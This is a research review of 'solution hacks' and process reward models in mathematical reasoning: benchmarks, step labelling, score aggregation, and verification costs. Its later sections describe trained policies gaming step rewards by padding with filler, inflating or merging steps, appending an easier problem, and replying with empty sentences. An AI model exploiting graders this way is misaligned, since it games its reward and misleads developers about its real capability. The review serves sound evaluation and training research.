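Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined whether solutions use the ability that a problem is supposed to test. In their definition, a response is a solution hack if it reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the targeted reasoning with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate method for that problem. They apply three tests:

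- **Targeted crux:** Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is supposed to test?
- **Capability bypass:** Does it avoid the targeted ability instead of using it in another legitimate way?
- **Derivational support:** Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Whether a technique is legitimate or a hack depends on the solution. For example, trying possible roots of an equation is acceptable if the method is accepted and the solver covers every possibility.

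Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They judged 35.2% of all the solutions, and 45.9% of those in mathematics, to be hacks. Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged, so these figures do not estimate how common hacking is. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study can't show how often experts would agree.

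For a larger set of solutions, the team used a detector in which three language models voted. The published counts cover 293 of the expert-labelled solutions:

| | Experts: hack | Experts: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: hack | 63 | 32 |
| Detector: clean | 40 | 158 |

The detector's recall was 0.61, and experts disagreed with about a third of its flags. It matched the experts on 75.4% of solutions, while labeling every solution clean would have matched them on 65%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these figures, is about 0.45.

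Ren and colleagues describe the detector's hack rates as lower bounds because it missed more hacks than it falsely flagged. But with these error rates, it would overestimate the hack rate whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The error rates come from the enriched sample and may differ elsewhere. When the team corrected an earlier auditor's results for the sampling, the estimated rate in mathematics rose from 31% to about 37% for the three strongest models at the time. This supports an undercount for those models but does not establish one for every model or difficulty level.

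The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists. These are percentages of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although only solutions with correct answers can meet the definition. The models given the easy problems were also stronger as a group, but the rate still rises, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%, when only the strongest version of each model family is counted.

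The effect on scores depends on hacks among credited answers, meaning those that the answer check accepted. Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy as the share of all problems with a correct answer and no hack:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of credited answers that are hacks)

The table gives results for five of the eleven models on the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, with all three subjects combined.

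| Model | Accuracy | Credited answers flagged as hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third after the adjustment. The voting rules may explain part of this change. Gemini was one of the three judges, and no judge could vote on its own solutions, so a Gemini solution was flagged only if both remaining judges agreed. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, two votes out of three were enough. Kimi-K3 had the lowest rate, 11.0%, among the models whose solutions all three judges voted on.

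The answer check was also lenient, accepting numbers within 5% of the reference, so some credited answers may simply be wrong.

### An instruction to avoid shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts. The strictest prompt required the model to name its method before starting, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess or a search. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The model declined to answer 27.3% of the problems, compared with none before.

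Those figures come from the paper's introduction. In its detailed mathematics results, accuracy instead fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.8% to 40.6%. In both sets of figures, most of the drop in accuracy came from answers that the detector had counted as hacks.

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive those answers properly, forbidding shortcuts would have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. A different prompt, which required proof that no other answer was possible, did raise it on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2%. But accuracy fell under the strictest prompt partly because that prompt required the models to withhold any answer they had guessed or found by search. The adjusted score also fell because some acceptable solutions were lost.

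### Six consecutive primes

One of Ren and colleagues' main examples shows a problem with their definition. The solver receives a 32-digit number, N, and must find six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model takes the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and looks for primes near it. It tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 and multiplies sequences of primes until one product equals N.

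The same method works on a smaller problem. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, so three consecutive primes with that product must include at least one below 10 and at least one above it. That leaves 5 × 7 × 11, which is 385, and 7 × 11 × 13, which is 1,001. No other set of primes has this product, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation.

For the same reason, the model's search proves its answer to the original problem, provided that it tested the primes and multiplied them correctly. Ren and colleagues say that the solution meets all three criteria for a hack because the model checks only that its candidate matches the given product, but in this problem a match rules out every other candidate. The solution may meet the first two criteria if the problem was meant to make solvers use a particular piece of number theory, but it does not meet the third, a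 lack of derivational support.

In another of their examples, the derivation is invalid in the ordinary sense. The problem is to find the greatest length of a tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model states a formula as known, checks it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substitutes 1,038. Three cases don't rule out a different formula. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, doubling each time, but at most 31 for six.

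| | Answer established | Answer not established |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted method | Complete standard proof | Standard proof with a gap |
| Other method | Search for the six primes | Tour formula checked on three cases |

Ren and colleagues count both solutions in the bottom row as hacks, so derivation-adjusted accuracy does not measure valid reasoning. The range of 8.2% to 44.1% also can't be read as the share of credited answers that lack proper support.

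Most of the flagged mathematics solutions probably lack a valid derivation. Guessed formulas, answers and patterns made up 77.1% of them, while numerical search and enumeration, the categories most likely to include conclusive searches, made up 16.3%. These shares are approximate because an earlier version of the detector often disagreed with experts about the type of shortcut.

The finding that models take more shortcuts on harder problems still holds under this distinction, and Wang and colleagues found a similar rise using a definition based on errors. The results also show that a correct answer is poor evidence that a model used a particular method. The changes in ranking are less certain because they depend on the voting rules and on treating valid searches as failures. The prompt experiment shows that models often had no derivation of the required kind, but a model with a conclusive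 search would also have had to decline to give one.

Whether it matters how a model reached a correct answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who only needs a list of six primes can accept one found by search, while a teacher testing number theory may not. Evaluators who accept any valid method can check that the solution is complete. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first check the final answer, then use a language model to check that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

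### Training on final answers

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a proof. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this encourages hacking, but they did not test it in training. In their comparison of successive models, the hack rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, before rising to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so these trends do not isolate the effect of the reward.

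Some evidence suggests that outcome rewards can improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a version of pass@k that credits an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A model rewarded for correct final answers scored highly on several mathematics benchmarks even when every repeated check had to find the reasoning correct, but it did not improve on the Minerva benchmark. The checker, a language model with only 8 billion parameters, may have missed subtle errors.

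Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one with an outcome reward based on final answers and the other with a reward from a model that graded whole solutions, including the reasoning, against a rubric for each problem. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems each copy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

| Training reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and approved reasoning |
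|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward also reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged the final solutions, so its judgments could have favoured the rubric-trained model, but a manual check found no such preference. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer and more detailed derivations, which give a model more chances to make small mistakes.

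## Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to give each step of a solution a score, usually between 0 and 1. To score the third step, it takes the problem and the first three steps as input. Developers can use a PRM to look for flawed derivations that a final-answer check misses. This requires no reference answer and takes little compute, since a PRM can score a whole solution in one pass. Developers also use PRMs to choose between several solutions to a problem and to supply rewards in training. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the model.

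### Correct steps and promising steps

A step score can estimate the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. It can also estimate the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach the right final answer, but this probability depends on the model that writes the continuation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a model that makes the second kind of estimate a value model, and argue that many supposed process reward models are value models.

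The urn problem shows how the two targets differ. Suppose a model solves it 90% of the time and its solution opens with one of these steps. The percentages are invented.

| Opening step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer from here |
|---|---|---|
| "The urn holds six balls altogether." | Yes | 90% |
| "There are 6 ways to choose which two draws are white." | Yes | 97% |
| "There are 4 ways to choose which two draws are white." | No | 60% |

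The first step is correct, but nothing else in the solution uses the total, so the step earns full marks for correctness without changing the chance of success. The third step is wrong, but a model that lists the arrangements will often correct the mistake, so the solution may still succeed.

The gap is wider on hard problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) includes a solution to a problem asking for the odd number t between 0 and 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The model that wrote it solved the problem in only 5.8% of its attempts. The first step restates the condition correctly, but the chance of success at that point is still only about 6%. Later the model tries t + 1 = 3 and correctly finds that this fails, which brings it hardly any closer to the answer, 17.

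Uesato and colleagues count both incorrect statements and steps that have to be undone as major mistakes, which mixes the two targets. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts this definition and also labels every step after the first major mistake incorrect, even steps that follow logically from the earlier ones.

### Three sources of labels

Human marking is the most direct source of step labels. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, all written by a model based on GPT-4. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also made progress towards the solution, and all other steps were negative. The distinction between neutral and positive steps records some information about usefulness, but the team discarded it by counting neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions. In an early phase,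 labellers could build a solution from alternative steps, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made no progress.

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. For most of the project, they stopped at the first step they marked negative. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current PRM had scored highly, because these exposed the PRM's mistakes. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer.

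Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human marking with sampled completions. They cut a solution off after the step in question, had a model finish it N times, and compared the final answers with the reference answer. If k completions are correct, the labels are:

soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Both labels measure the chance of success. If the model repairs a wrong step 30% of the time, that step counts as good under the hard label with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% for four completions and 94% for eight. The correct first step in the problem about t would count as bad if all eight of its completions failed, which has probability 0.942⁸, or 62%.

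Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared the hard labels with their marks. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were right. Accuracy fell with more completions. They attribute this to false positives, which fits the calculation above. The sample contains only grade-school problems, where a correct step rarely leaves the model with a 6% chance of success. The method also takes a lot of compute, since labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires generating 80 continuations.

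A third approach is to use a model to judge whether each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The judge evaluates correctness directly, but a PRM trained on its labels learns its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also combined the judge with completions, keeping a solution for training only if both methods identified the same step as the first error. About 40% of the solutions met this condition.

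### Turning step scores into one score

An evaluator has to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions, and the rule for combining them can determine which solution ranks higher. Suppose a PRM scores solution A's three steps 0.95, 0.70 and 0.98, and each of solution B's six steps 0.90.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.98 | 0.90 | A |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
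| Product | 0.65 | 0.53 | A |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.90 | B |
| Sum | 2.63 | 5.40 | B |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Six steps that are each 90% likely to be correct leave a 47% chance of at least one error, but the minimum is still 0.9. Splitting a step with a score of 0.81 into two steps with scores of 0.9 also leaves the product unchanged but can raise the minimum. However, if the PRM gives correct steps scores slightly below 1, the product penalises long solutions for their length alone.

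The sum favours long solutions because any step with a positive score increases it. Padding can also raise the mean. If solution A gains a useless fourth step with a score of 0.99, its mean rises to 0.905 and overtakes B's, although A's doubtful second step is unchanged.

These arguments for the product depend on the scores measuring correctness. If the scores instead estimate the chance of success, a good solution to a hard problem might score 0.1, 0.5 and then 0.95 as it gets past the difficult parts. The last score already reflects the earlier steps, while the product, about 0.05, penalizes the solution for the problem's initial difficulty. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the difference by using PRMs to pick one of eight solutions to each problem. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on completions, and the product and minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.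 Wang, Li and colleagues had used the minimum, even though their labels estimate the chance of success.

With a PRM trained on human labels, it may make little difference whether a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores. Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

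A low minimum score does not always indicate a faulty step in the working. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Those PRMs behaved much like models that score only the outcome.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of step scores on fixed solutions. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The test excludes later steps because it is debatable whether they count as correct. For example, if a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the right answer.

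The measure is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, called F1:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer locates the first error exactly, and C is the share of sound solutions it passes. A scorer that passes everything has a C of 100% and an F1 of 0.

Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labeled the solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label, adding a fourth and fifth expert if needed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. The discarded solutions were probably harder or more ambiguous than the rest, so ProcessBench scores may overstate the models' ability. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

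The table gives results that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025. The last two columns cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four collections.

| Scorer | Average F1 | First errors located | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 64.8% | 78.8% |
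| o1-mini (prompted) | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The best scorer was a general reasoning model that could work through each step before giving a verdict. Dedicated PRMs seem to have advanced slowly since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports a comparison in which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the strongest overall result, though the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems. General models have improved far more since o1-mini, so the most accurate step checker today is probably one of them, though it costs much more to run than a small PRM.

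Zhang and colleagues also used ProcessBench to compare sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from each source. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a solution with the right answer from a set of eight, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
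| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two columns of results rank the sources in opposite orders. When a PRM picks solutions, it is scored on whether the final answer is right, so it gains nothing by rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through flawed working. The differences in the last column are small, however, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. The fairest comparison is between the judge's labels and those from completions, because they cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, written by another model.

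The PRM trained on completions passed 91% of error-free GSM8K solutions but only 41% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions. A PRM that estimates the chance of success would show this drop, because attempts at hard problems often fail even after correct steps. The pass rate of the PRM trained on human labels fell only from 95% to 87%. But another model, trained on Math-Shepherd's original labels, passed 94% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions and located just 7% of the errors in the flawed ones, so the type of label does not fully explain these results.

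A PRM could add most to a final-answer check when a solution has a right answer but wrong steps. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the error in 58.1% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four collections, and its 7-billion-parameter version did so in 53.9%. The other PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 3.8% and 38.2%.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested finer distinctions. GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 test cases in nine categories, such as contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Reviewers checked a tenth of the cases by hand and approved slightly over 92% of the changes. The best model in early 2025 scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

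One category consists of redundant steps, which are true but unnecessary. Open PRMs averaged 50.5 on it, and people scored 80.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on it and 73.9 on the categories that test soundness. Training a model to judge correctness does not teach it to mark down redundant steps, so the low score is due more to what the model was trained to do than to a failure to do it.

### Rewording and corruption

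A good step score should stay the same when someone rewords a solution and fall when someone breaks its logic. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They had GPT-4o rephrase, lengthen or shorten solutions from ProcessBench, or reorder the wording within a step. These changes moved the average score by at most 0.04.

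When the team changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. The team also paired solutions with unrelated questions and inserted unfounded assumptions into the reasoning. Penalties for these changes varied widely, and some corrupted solutions kept high scores. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about which PRM better detects a mismatched question, so the two cannot be ranked on that test from these results.

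Some of the unevenness may be due to the PRMs' different targets. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and Tiwari and colleagues used its last score. Qwen's is meant to detect the first error, and they used its minimum score. In one solution, they inserted the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, then left the original calculation in place. The assumption is a flaw in the argument, but it doesn't necessarily make the right answer less likely.

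Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, but these tests support a weaker claim. Changing a number in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, so a pure fluency detector would not have lowered its score by 0.85. Their stronger evidence comes from policies trained on the scores.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the PRM's input. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a PRM picked one. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 24.8% without selection, 33.0% when the PRM was given the question, 31.1% when it was given no question, and about 23% when it was given a different question. Removing half of a solution's steps changed the PRM's scores more than removing the question did.

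Xu and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a text is consistent, not whether the reasoning answers the question. But scores change sharply when the question is wrong, which shows that the process reward model (PRM) does use the question when it has one. Removing the question may remove little information, because a solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it needs. Still, a PRM that scores a solution well without the question cannot be checking whether the solution copied the question correctly.

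### What checking each step costs

Checking a solution's steps with language models can use far more tokens than writing the solution. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a system that rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps and has judges examine each one. The system then either certifies the answer or returns no answer. On a set of science questions, it used about 44,800 output tokens per problem, compared with 5,300 for a single solution.

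The table gives results for the main configuration, built from open models with 14 and 20 billion parameters. Coverage is the share of attempts that end in a certified answer.

| Problems | Accuracy without checking | Precision of certified answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 94.7% | 21.1% |
| MATH-500 (first 100) | 96.7% | 98.5% | 86.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 56.3% | 87.6% | 35.0% |

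Whether certification is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. On 90 AIME attempts, certification withheld 26 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so it raises the score if 45c is greater than 26, or c is above about 0.6. On 300 MATH-500 attempts, it withheld 34 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so c would have to be above about 5.7. Both thresholds ignore the computation required, and the AIME threshold is based on only 19 certified answers.

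The low coverage came mostly from software errors rather than strict judging. Of the 90 AIME attempts, 69 ended in software errors and two in a recorded decision to decline. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed while the system was rewriting the solution, before any judge had seen it. A more robust system could therefore have a much better balance of benefits and drawbacks.

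Voting is a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens. The solver answers each science question eight times, and the evaluator keeps an answer only if enough of the attempts agree. At 35% coverage, 82.9% of the kept answers were correct, compared with 87.6% for step checking. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it is unclear which method is better. With 30 attempts, voting used 1.57 times as many tokens as step checking, and 92.7% of the kept answers were correct at 41% coverage.

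Unlike voting, step checking also produces a derivation that a reader can inspect. Gupta and colleagues had an outside language model assess all 105 certified science solutions without the reference answers. It rejected the reasoning in 25 of the 92 solutions whose answers were correct. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the model was given a shortened version of each derivation and no person checked its verdicts. Pairs of open models that audited the same solutions accepted about nine in ten, but their kappa was close to zero, so they hardly agreed on which ones to reject.

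## How step rewards are gamed

A policy trained on scores from a process reward model (PRM) can change its solutions to raise the combined score, and the easiest way to do that depends on the rule that combines the step scores. The table uses invented scores to show how three common rules can give a higher score to a worse or equally flawed response.

| Rule | Ordinary solution | Reward | Exploit | Reward |
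|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Three real steps, each with a perfect score of 1 | 3.0 | Ten filler steps at 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Fraction of correct steps | Five steps, one of them wrong | 0.80 | The same mistake among twenty steps | 0.95 |
| Minimum | Five steps, the weakest at 0.7 | 0.70 | One harmless sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 |

Policies in published experiments have found versions of all three exploits.

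### Sums and filler steps

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by adding up the rewards that follow it. If rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i of an n-step solution, the return for step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Some developers also give later rewards less weight. Because a sum favours long solutions, a policy can gain by writing more steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a PRM that gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. This removes the reward for wrong steps but not for steps that only discuss the problem, which are rarely wrong. The table shows a nine-step solution from their training data. The last column gives the return under their alternative rule, explained below.

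| Step | Type | PRM score | Return under a sum | Return under a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
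| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the planning steps have positive returns and all the solving steps have negative returns, including the two that the PRM scored highly. A policy that stopped after step 3 would receive 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt.

Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving. One policy was asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. It wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about identities it could use. The last step was an instruction to add up the results, but the policy had not calculated any. Training with the sum of step rewards collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

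Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found a different kind of filler. Policies trained with two existing types of PRM wrote increasingly long, repetitive responses, and their rewards rose while their accuracy fell. Summing step rewards encourages this, because the policy can be rewarded again each time it repeats a true statement.

### Fractions and the number of steps

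If the reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, filler cannot raise it above 1. But the policy can still change the fraction by dividing the same mathematics into steps differently.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using a generative PRM, which writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. One of their rules was

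reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 if it does not. Suppose the PRM rejects a solution because of one wrong step. The solution earns 0.379 if it has 19 steps and 0.390 if it has 39. That difference looks negligible, but Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the PRM rejects every response in a group, and half have 19 steps and half have 39, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. When the PRM accepts some responses and rejects others, its overall verdict has much more influence than the fraction. The incentive to split steps is therefore strongest when the PRM gives every response the same verdict.

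Rahman and colleagues observed this behaviour and called it step inflation. For one problem, the policy wrote 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270, splitting simple additions into several calculations. The training reward rose steadily, but the rule produced the lowest test accuracy of the four they compared.

Another reward rule led policies to merge steps. It gave each of a solution's K steps a reward of 1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, so a fully correct solution's rewards summed to 1 however many steps it had. The bias towards merging came from the next stage, which subtracted the average reward over all steps in the group from each reward, divided by the standard deviation, and then summed the normalized rewards from each step onwards.

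Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. Their eleven step rewards are one 1 and ten 0.1s, which average 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above the average. Each of the ten steps is 0.08 below it, and the first step's total includes all ten shortfalls, which add up to 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.26 gives +3.2 for the single step and −3.2 for the first of the ten, although both solutions are correct.

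This component had a weight of only 0.2 in the final reward, but policies still learned to put whole solutions into one step. The PRM tried to divide that step into parts and usually marked the first part correct, so the solution could earn 1/1 even if a later part was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues did not restrict the format of responses at first, and policies also learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that they could solve. The PRM graded the appended problem and gave a reward of 1, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The team prevented this by requiring exactly one answer, with no text after it.

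### Minimums and empty responses

Padding can't raise a response's minimum step reward, because an extra step either lowers the minimum or leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, the safest response is a short one that contains nothing that could be wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, using the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model (PRM), as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM is designed to detect the first wrong step, and the sentence contains no mistake.

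A policy gains more by answering with an empty sentence when the problems are harder. Suppose a solution's minimum score is 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it contains an error, while the empty sentence scores 0.99. A policy that solves 70% of the problems averages 0.66, so it gains 0.33 by switching to the empty sentence. A policy that solves 3% averages 0.12 and gains 0.87.

### The score of the last step

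Tiwari and colleagues trained the same policy with a second PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, using the score of the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. The policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions. To find out how much of the increase came from their wording, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the increase that disappeared was

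(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. The other 57% does not measure improved reasoning, because rephrasing preserves wrong mathematics as well as right, and a PRM can reward an argument for looking thorough. Rephrasing may also slightly lower the score of any solution. In the team's tests on fixed solutions, it lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average, and the same reduction here would bring the style share down to 38%. The calculation covers only one policy and one PRM.

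The PRM's reward rose so far without a matching rise in accuracy, which is stronger evidence of hacking than the low accuracy alone. The low accuracy does not show that a final-answer reward would have worked better. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems with final-answer rewards, and the model still solved none of the 2024 AIME problems. In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues searched for short token sequences that inflate the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well against the small Skywork PRM but not against Qwen's, although the policy hacked Qwen's faster in training.

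### PURE and the minimum-based return

Cheng and colleagues proposed a method called PURE, which replaces the sum of future scores with their minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, then

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

In the nine-step example, step 7 has the lowest score, −0.70. Steps 1 to 7 all receive that value as their return, and the last two receive 0. The planning steps therefore get no positive return from an attempt that later goes wrong, and returns do not grow with the number of steps.

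In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight before adding:

weightᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

Low scores receive most of the weight, especially when T is small. With T at 0.1, the team's setting, the first step of the example receives about −0.66. The approximation lets developers keep existing code that sums rewards.

The team trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives their average accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column shows results when final-answer rewards were available for a tenth of the problems.

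| Model | Before training | Step rewards only | Final-answer rewards only | Step rewards and 10% final-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone did about as well as final-answer rewards. Runs that used step rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps, though the compute needed to run the PRM offsets some of that saving.

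Adding the final-answer rewards raised the averages by 2 to 4 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of the 4-point gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5% (24 to 33 problems). The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points.

The mixture's clearer benefit was that training stayed stable, whereas hacking began at about step 270 with step rewards alone. The table reports each run's best checkpoint, so it does not show the damage from the later hacking.

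In every experiment that used only step rewards, Cheng and colleagues found that the hacked policies wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They explain that the PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not the response ends there.

PURE therefore delayed the kind of collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw within 100 steps. Several differences could explain the delay. Cheng and colleagues mostly used larger policies that had some success on their problems, so honest attempts could earn good rewards. Tiwari and colleagues used a small policy on very hard problems, where an empty response offered a much larger gain. The teams also used different PRMs and applied the minimum differently. Tiwari and colleagues gave every part of a response the same reward, whereas PURE gives no step reward to anything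 after the worst step. No experiment has tested these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

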